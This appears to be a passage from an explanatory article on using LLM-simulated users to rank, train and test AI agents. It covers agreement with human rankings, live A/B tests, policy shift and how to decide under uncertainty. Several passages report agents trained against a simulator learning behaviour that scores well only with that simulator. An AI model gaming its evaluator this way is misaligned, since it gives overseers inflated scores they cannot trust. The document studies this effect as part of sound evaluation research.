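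Much of the correlation with people comes from two small Qwen models that are last in all three rankings. Without them, the correlation for Qwen3-Max falls from 0.82 to 0.71. Among the seven models that people ranked highest, the correlation is 0.21 for Qwen3-Max and 0.14 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Correlations tend to fall when the candidates are closer together, but picking the best model means choosing among these close candidates.

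Some errors are clearly specific to particular models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks second when it also plays the user, but tenth when Qwen3-Max plays the user and ninth with people. Qwen3-Max ranks third when it also plays the user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro does and eighth with people. Letting one of the candidates play the user is therefore risky.

The simulators and the annotators also judged slightly different things. The annotators gave an overall preference, while the simulators tracked emotion and trust. In sampled conversations, Zhu and colleagues noticed that Gemini often spoke as if it were on the user's side, and that Claude sounded more like an outside helper. They suggest that this difference affected people's judgments more than the simulators' judgments.

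Training an agent with a simulator creates another error of this kind. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Max as the user, which raised its score from 3.4 to 28.7, above all 15 models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, the trained model scored 18.9, still a large improvement but behind seven of the 15. It probably learned some behaviour that scores well only with Qwen3-Max. Zhu and colleagues didn't include the trained model in the human comparison, so its rank with people is unknown.

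### A simulator that makes learning too easy

Simulated users can also favour one type of method. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested ways to learn a person's writing style. The system summarises an article, the user edits the summary for an audience such as children or managers, and the system tries to improve its next summary. One method puts the five most recent edits into the prompt as examples, another keeps a written list of the user's preferences, and the baseline ignores the edits.

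When GPT-4o played the user, both methods beat the baseline after one edited summary and then stopped improving. Among human users, only the group whose system kept a list of preferences had to edit the last of ten summaries significantly less than the first (p = 0.003).

This is weak evidence that the ranking changed. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30 people, only eight of them in the group that improved. Everyone in that group seems to have only deleted sentences. The system that kept a list was also slower, which may have driven away the people who cared most about the task. Gröner and Chiou therefore don't trust the improvement and conclude that neither method helped people. They also warn that the high exclusion rate threatens the validity of the human experiment.

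That conclusion is also too strong, because the thirteen people who used the system that learned from examples are too few to rule out a useful improvement. A significant change in one small group but not in the other doesn't show that the two methods differ.

The differences in how people and GPT-4o edit are better established. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did. GPT-4o's edits were also more extreme and more consistent, which makes a preference easier to infer. This inflates the measured performance of both methods that learn from edits but not that of the baseline, so the error doesn't cancel in the comparison.

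### Comparisons with live tests

A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns real customers to two versions of a service, which avoids the problem of paid participants who don't care about the result. *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used one to check eight ways of simulating shoppers. An online shop had compared a new policy for ranking products with an older one, and the researchers ran the same two policies in simulation, with 5,000 simulated shoppers each. They measured how much the new policy changed clicks per product shown.

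All eight simulators predicted the direction of the change correctly, but the size of the predicted change ranged from 0.004 times the real one (an untrained Qwen3.5-2B) to 2.154 times (GPT-6-Luna). The paper's own simulator, OPTD, was the closest, at 0.713 times.

Getting the direction right is not very impressive here, because there was only one pair of policies and a coin flip would have been right half of the time. All eight simulators were tested on that same pair, so their results aren't eight independent tests. Zhao and colleagues give no error ranges. An effect of 0.004 times the real one is practically zero and could easily come out negative in another run.

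The size of the gain also matters when the new policy costs money. Suppose it costs 0.5 to run and the real gain is worth 1. A simulator that shows 0.297 of the real effect, as one called STA did, would lead the designer to reject a policy worth adopting. If the real gain is only 0.3, a simulator that multiplies it by 2.154 would show a gain of 0.65, and the designer would adopt a policy that loses money.

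Matching the average click rate didn't guarantee a realistic response to the new policy. In separate tests on single shopping sessions, the simulator Customer-R1 missed the real click rate by 0.023, compared with 0.108 for STA. But Customer-R1 reproduced only 0.191 of the policy's effect, less than STA did.

In an earlier study, from 2024, Google researchers gave a calibrated simulator a more limited role. They used it to choose which policies for asking users about their preferences to test in live experiments with a recommender system. A simulator used this way only has to keep the best policy among those it selects, because the live experiment then identifies the winner. In the invented example with five agents, a live test of the simulator's top two would have included A.

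### Where the reference ranking comes from

Ranking agreement is only as informative as the human ranking used for the comparison. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a framework that tests ranking agreement, how closely simulated users match people as a group, and how faithfully each simulated user represents a particular person. They applied it to nine agents that build things such as web apps and games.

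The framework leaves the choice of reference ranking to the researcher. In their own application, Zhou and colleagues took it from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each user's reactions, and the satisfaction score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all classifiable reactions + stops)

The reference therefore comes from real users' behaviour as interpreted by a language model. The same model labels the simulated users' reactions, so if it mislabels replies to one agent in both sets of conversations, the two rankings can agree more than they should. The formula also counts every stop in the agent's favour, so a user who leaves annoyed without replying adds as much to the score as one who accepts the work. A simulator could match this ranking well and still be wrong about how many people give up.

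If people with harder projects tended to choose certain agents, those agents would rank too low. Assigning agents to people at random would prevent this.

Of the six simulators tested, the one from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, ranked the agents most like people did, with a τ of 0.67. If there are no ties, that means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as people did. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 matched people best as a group, but its τ was 0.44, or 26 pairs. A difference of four pairs among nine agents is too small to show which simulator ranks agents better. MIMESIS, which had reproduced success rates on τ-bench unusually well, had the lowest ranking agreement of the six. It could read what the agent wrote but was not given the files the agent produced, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

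A simulated user can behave realistically and still favour one agent. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and praise it more warmly. None of the four existing evaluation methods they tried detected the change. Their ranking test did, but agreement fell by only 0.04 because most pairs of agents didn't include the favoured one.

Simulated users can also hide real differences between agents without favouring either one. In one case, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both image files, and another delivered only instructions for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

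### When to expect the same winner

Simulated users and people are most likely to agree when the gaps between agents are large. The small Qwen models came last with every simulated user in both benchmarks, and in EIBench they came last with people too.

When candidates score closely, simulated users and people will reliably pick the same winner only if the simulator's errors affect the candidates equally. A designer can often judge this in advance by checking whether the candidates differ in the behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. In the ask-or-act example, suppose that simulated users never leave, but 18% of real people leave when the assistant asks a question. The candidates are an assistant that asks and is then always right, one that asks and is then right 90% of the time, and one that acts at once.

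| Assistant | Simulated users: nobody leaves | People: 18% leave after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then always right | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Asks, then right 90% of the time | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Acts at once | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The simulator ranks the two assistants that ask questions correctly relative to each other, because it overstates both scores by similar amounts. The assistant that acts right away comes last with the simulator but first with people.

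## Deciding under the uncertainty that remains and testing with real users

Acting at once wins with people in that last comparison because 18% of them leave after a question, and asking is the better policy only below 15%. In practice, the 18% would be an estimate. Suppose it comes from 200 sessions in which the assistant asked a question and 36 people left. (To keep the arithmetic short, nobody leaves unless the assistant asks.) The 95% interval is

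0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 0.18 ± 0.053

The interval runs from about 13% to 23%, which includes the switching value of 15%, so the designer can't yet tell which policy is better. About 630 sessions would narrow the interval to 3 points either side of the estimate. Even then, if the estimate stayed at 18%, the lower end would be almost exactly at the switching value.

### When more data is worth its cost

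The designer can decide before the interval excludes 15%. If we treat the uncertainty about the leaving rate as a bell curve centred on 18%, there is about a 13% chance that the true rate is below 15% and acting is the wrong choice. The loss in that case is usually small, because acting loses only 0.01 completed tasks per request for each percentage point the rate is below 15%. Averaged over all the possible rates, choosing to act loses about 0.0018 completed tasks per request, or 18 in 10,000 requests.

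That is the most that perfect knowledge of the leaving rate could add. Another 430 sessions, for a total of 630, would provide about half of that gain, or 0.0009 per request. To collect them, the assistant has to ask 430 people a question, at an estimated loss of 0.03 tasks each, or 13 tasks in total. The gain therefore exceeds the loss if the assistant will handle more than about 14,000 further requests. If it will handle only 2,000, the designer should stop measuring and let it act.

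*Test & Roll* (2018) works out this trade-off for marketing tests in which a company shows each version to a sample from a limited pool of customers, then gives everyone else the winner. The method chooses the test size that maximises total expected profit. It weighs each wrong decision by the profit it would lose, whereas an ordinary significance test treats all wrong decisions as equally bad.

### What an average hides

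Suppose 100 of the 200 people had marked their request as urgent, and 31 of them left, compared with 5 of the other 100. The overall rate of leaving is still 18%, but the best policy is now to ask only the people who haven't marked their request as urgent.

| Policy | Not in a hurry (5% leave) | In a hurry (31% leave) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Never ask | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
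| Ask only people who aren't in a hurry | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Splitting the data makes the decision easier here, although it usually makes decisions harder because each group is smaller. The 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 11% for one group and 23% to 41% for the other, so both exclude 15%, while the interval for everyone together includes it. The designer has to define the groups before looking at who left, because a search through enough traits will always find one that seems to separate the people who left from those who stayed.

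The third policy also requires the assistant to guess which group a person belongs to. If it guesses correctly with probability *a*, the policy scores 0.72 + 0.13 × *a*, which is better than never asking only if *a* is above about 62%.

### Adaptive policies and worst-case policies

An assistant without such labels can learn about each person from how they respond. Suppose the same people keep returning with new requests, and someone who leaves abandons only the current request. A simple adaptive policy asks each person a question on every request until the first time they leave, then acts without asking on all their later requests.

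This policy starts badly, scoring 0.77 on the first request. Its total overtakes that of never asking at the fifth request, and after ten requests it is ahead by 0.15 completed tasks per person. Over those ten requests, people in a hurry complete an average of 0.50 fewer tasks each than they would if the policy never asked, while the others complete 0.80 more.

Changing the kind of question may burden people less than this. Pranav M R and colleagues describe an earlier design tool, A-MPQC, that adapts as the user answers or rejects questions. It can ask for a free response, offer several choices or ask a yes-or-no question, and these take different amounts of effort to answer.

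A more cautious designer can choose the policy that scores best at the worst plausible leaving rate. If the rate could be anywhere from 13% to 23%, asking scores 0.72 at worst, while acting scores 0.80 whatever the rate, so the designer would choose acting. Little is lost by being cautious here, because asking would score only 0.02 more even if the true rate were 13%.

The worst-case rule can lose much more when the range is wide. With a range of 2% to 20%, it still picks acting, because asking could score as little as 0.75. But if the true rate is 2%, acting loses 0.13, whereas asking loses at most 0.05 across the range. A designer who wants to limit the loss from a wrong choice, instead of securing the highest minimum score, should therefore choose asking. The worst-case rule's choice also depends on the assumed upper end of the range. If the designer lowers it from 20% to 14%, the rule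 picks asking as well.

### People respond to the new policy

All of these estimates come from people's reactions to the old policy. A new policy can change both those reactions and the situations in which they occur, which is called policy shift. Robert Lucas described a version of this in economics, now known as the Lucas critique. A relationship in historical data may stop holding when the government changes its policy, because people adjust their decisions.

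Suppose the old assistant asks a question in one in five requests, and 12% of people leave when it does. Asking seems to score 0.83, so the designer deploys an assistant that always asks. People get tired of the questions, the leaving rate rises to 20%, and the score for asking falls to 0.75. If the designer now recalibrates, never asking will score higher under the fitted model. Both leaving rates were accurate for the policy that produced them. If the rate rises steadily from 10% when the assistant rarely asks to 20% when it always asks, the best policy is to ask in a quarter of requests, for an average score of 0.806. The designer can't find this policy from either set of logs alone.

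Policy shift can also make a simulator inaccurate even if it reproduces the old data perfectly. Some simulators are told how the conversation should end, for example successfully. In an example from *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), users open with request A or request B equally often. The old agent succeeds with every A and half of the Bs, so two-thirds of its successful conversations open with A. A stricter new agent succeeds with half of the As and 10% of the Bs, so the share rises to five-sixths. A simulator fitted to the old logs will still open a "successful" conversation with A two-thirds of the time, which is too low for the new agent. More of the old data won't correct this.

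Errors like this can build up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far a policy's simulated score can be from its real one:

gap ≤ *R* × (*H* × δ₀ + (*H* − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_{*H*−1})

*H* is the number of turns and *R* is the largest possible reward per turn. Each δ measures how differently the simulator and real people respond at that turn. Early errors have larger multipliers because they affect every turn that follows. If δ is the same at every turn, lengthening the conversation from 10 turns to 20 raises the limit from 55 × *R* × δ to 210 × *R* × δ. The actual gap may be far smaller, since errors can cancel.

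The definition of δ matters more to a designer than the size of the limit. The error δ is averaged over real conversations with the policy under evaluation, so a simulator's accuracy on the old policy's logs is the wrong number to put into the formula.

Simulated users can also change when real ones would not. A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most traits unspecified, and a language model may fill them in differently depending on which agent it talks to. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls this user drift. Two health-coaching agents may then appear to differ in quality when they have been talking to different kinds of client. To detect drift, the paper compares traits that no agent could alter, such as the user's race. If these differ between the two agents' users, other traits that affect the result may differ too. Specifying the relevant traits in the description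 reduces the problem.

### Keep the policy, recalibrate or experiment

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when a simulator fitted to past data may be out of date. The operator can keep the current policy, recalibrate the simulator on data from that policy, or pay to try other actions.

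Data from ordinary use covers only the actions that the current policy takes. A shop that sells out doesn't learn whether it could have sold more. Likewise, an assistant that never asks questions can't learn from its logs that people have become more willing to answer them. Recalibrating the simulator every day wouldn't help, because it would keep its old value for the untried action.

The theoretical results give conditions for each choice. If nothing has changed, no strategy does better than keeping the policy. If a change has ended and the ordinary data reveals the new best action, recalibration is enough. Trying other actions can help if the ordinary data doesn't reveal the new best action, or if the system keeps changing and recalibration lags behind.

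Detecting a change hidden from the ordinary data always has a price. Suppose that trying the wrong action loses at least *p*. A method that detects the change 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, must lose on average at least

(1 − 0.05 − 0.20) × *p* = 0.75 × *p*

when nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues therefore distinguish exploration, which may try other actions anywhere and at any time, from an experiment on a sample over a fixed period. The operator uses the simulator to estimate what an experiment will lose and rejects any that would exceed a budget. The real loss can exceed that budget if the simulator is wrong.

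One simulation compared the strategies on 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, with the operator choosing how much to stock. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy gained more than about 3% over keeping the original policy. When mistakes were expensive but demand shifted at only a few machines, in a way that ordinary sales didn't show directly, recalibration usually gained 12% to 18%. Experiments were most useful when mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at many machines. In that case, when ordinary sales didn't directly show the shift at the worst-affected machines, the median gain was 72% with experiments and 51% with recalibration alone.

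Exploration was risky when nothing had changed and mistakes caused large losses. One exploring strategy earned 16% to 30% less than the original policy, and another earned 87% to 96% less. Experiments typically lost about 2%. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating how much each test would lose, but picking tests at random from the candidates worked about as well as ranking them by simulated gain.

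Demand in this simulation changes regardless of what the operator stocks, so the results apply to outside changes but not to people reacting to the policy. The assistant could still run a similar small experiment with an estimated loss. If it normally acts at once, it could ask a random 2% of people a question to keep the estimate of the leaving rate up to date. At an estimated loss of 0.03 per question, this lowers the average score by 0.0006 per request.

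### Checking a simulator on policies it was not fitted to

A designer can test for policy shift before deployment by fitting a simulator to conversations with one agent and trying it on a very different one. Google researchers collected data for this in *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), paying 897 people to shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and had a worse search engine. People reported average satisfaction of 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, and average frustration of 0.06 and 0.16 respectively.

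The researchers built three kinds of simulated shopper. The first followed only a prompt, the second also saw three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was a language model trained on the human conversations. In the test, the second and third had access only to conversations with the good assistant. When paired with the bad one, both became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had done. The shopper with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

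This is good evidence that a fitted simulator can work for agents other than the one in its data, but the test covered only one kind of bad assistant. Designers also usually hope to move from a worse agent to a better one. Meshi and colleagues found similar results in that direction, but they tested only the simulator that used examples because they had too few conversations with the bad assistant to train the other.

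A language model scored the frustration in this comparison by reading the conversations. It exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants, and its scores correlated only weakly with people's own reports (about 0.17). Human readers did no better. Nobody has yet trained a shopping assistant with these simulated users and tested it on people. Meshi and Goldman (2026) say in *ConvApparel*, Google's summary of the work, that how realistic a simulator must be for training is still an open question.

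Training an agent on a simulator is a harder test of the simulator, because the agent can learn to exploit its errors. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Participants read short posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written them. Explanations pointed out features to look for without giving the answer. The researchers fitted a simulator to 21,263 of these decisions, then trained a language model to write explanations that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

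New participants then judged new posts. The researchers left the simulator unchanged and compared its predictions with 11,774 decisions made with four kinds of explanation.

| What the explanation writer was trained to do | Predicted accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Help simulated readers fitted to people | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Help simulated readers fitted to a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
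| Identify the author correctly itself | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Write explanations that people prefer | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The simulator correctly predicted which policy would win, but it predicted a lead of 16.1 points over the runner-up, and the real lead was 8.6. Its average error across the eight combinations of explanation type and true author was only 4.5 points, but its largest overestimate was for the one policy trained on the simulator. A designer should therefore expect the winning policy to do worse with people than in simulation, even if the simulator looks accurate overall.

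The second row isolates the value of human data, because Shu and colleagues trained that writer in the same way but on a language model's decisions instead of people's. The language model answered 76.4% of the original questions correctly, compared with 51.3% for people, so it was a poor guide to what people would find helpful. Training on real decisions instead improved people's accuracy by more than 8 points. But the new participants came from the same website as the original ones, so the experiment tested a change of policy but not of population.

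### Useful training despite a wrong model of patience

A simulated user can be wrong about when people stop and still teach an agent something useful. The image-request study by Pranav M R and colleagues is a good example. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details and gave the assistant a short request based on the rest. The assistant asked questions and then wrote a full description. Its reward was

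number of hidden details recovered / number of hidden details

The reward had no penalty for asking a question. Some simulated users answered everything. The others had limited patience, meaning the number of questions they would answer, which the researchers drew from

P(patience ≤ *b*) = (*b* / *B*)^1.5

where *B* is the largest number of questions the assistant could ask. With *B* = 10, about 35% of users stop after five answers or fewer. The researchers chose the exponent of 1.5 by hand so that users would become more likely to stop as the conversation went on.

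In simulation, training with patient users raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the trained and untrained assistants recovered about the same share, so the improvement came from asking questions. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too. The assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users. The researchers therefore tested the patient-trained assistant with real users.

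The 76 participants each completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for 456 rounds in total. They could see the target photograph, wrote their own requests and answered up to 15 questions.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
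| Gain in similarity, description to reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The similarity scores come from a model that compares texts and images, so they don't measure how satisfied people were. People read and wrote more words in total with the trained assistant because both the questions and the answers were longer.

The patience formula makes stopping depend only on the number of questions, so it can't explain why people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant. At the study's limit of 15, it would predict about 9.5 answers with either assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. Longer questions may also have tired them sooner, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, patience depends on the policy, so measuring it with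 the untrained assistant would have given the wrong value for the trained one.

The training still helped because a question that brings out more missing details is useful whether the user answers three questions or ten. If one assistant recovers more details than another after any given number of answers, it will also recover more overall, as long as the pattern of when users stop is the same for both. People stopped sooner with the trained assistant, but its questions brought out enough extra details to make up for that. Its advantage was clearest after three to five answers.

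The study also left out the decision that depends most on patience, which is whether to ask another question. The assistant asked one every turn, and the person decided when to stop. Stopping didn't ruin the task, whereas people who leave in the ask-or-act example get nothing. When the trained assistants decided in simulation whether to keep asking, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. The human result is therefore good evidence that simulated users can teach an assistant what to ask, but it doesn't test whether they can teach it when to ask.

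### What to report

A report on a policy chosen with simulated users should let readers redo the decision with their own values. For the ask-or-act example, it might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumed values and their sources | Question cost of 0.05, set by hand; guesses right 80% of the time, from checked tasks; leaving rate of 18%, from 200 sessions |
| Switching values | Asking beats acting if fewer than 15% leave, with the other values fixed |
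| Intervals | 13% to 23% for the leaving rate, so the choice between always and never asking is unsettled |
| Who the researchers measured | 100 people with urgent requests and 100 without, all using the old assistant; number excluded and why |
| Live comparison | Never asking against asking only people who aren't in a hurry; predicted scores of 0.80 and 0.85, next to the scores with people |

The entry on who was measured should name the old policy as well as the people, because a leaving rate describes how those people reacted to that policy. It should also give the results with the excluded people included, since including them can weaken the main result, as it did in the Overcooked experiment.

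The live comparison needs enough people to detect the predicted difference. With about 1,140 requests for each policy, all from different people, the 95% interval for the difference extends 3 points either side of the estimate. If the true advantage is 5 points, this test will distinguish it from zero about nine times in ten. When people return often, the designer should assign each person to one policy for the whole test, so that they have time to get used to it. The test then needs more requests, because repeated requests from one person carry less information than requests from different people.

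The designer should record the predicted scores before the test begins. If the new policy was predicted to lead by 5 points but leads by 2 with real users, it may still be worth deploying, but the next simulated lead of 3 points deserves much less confidence.
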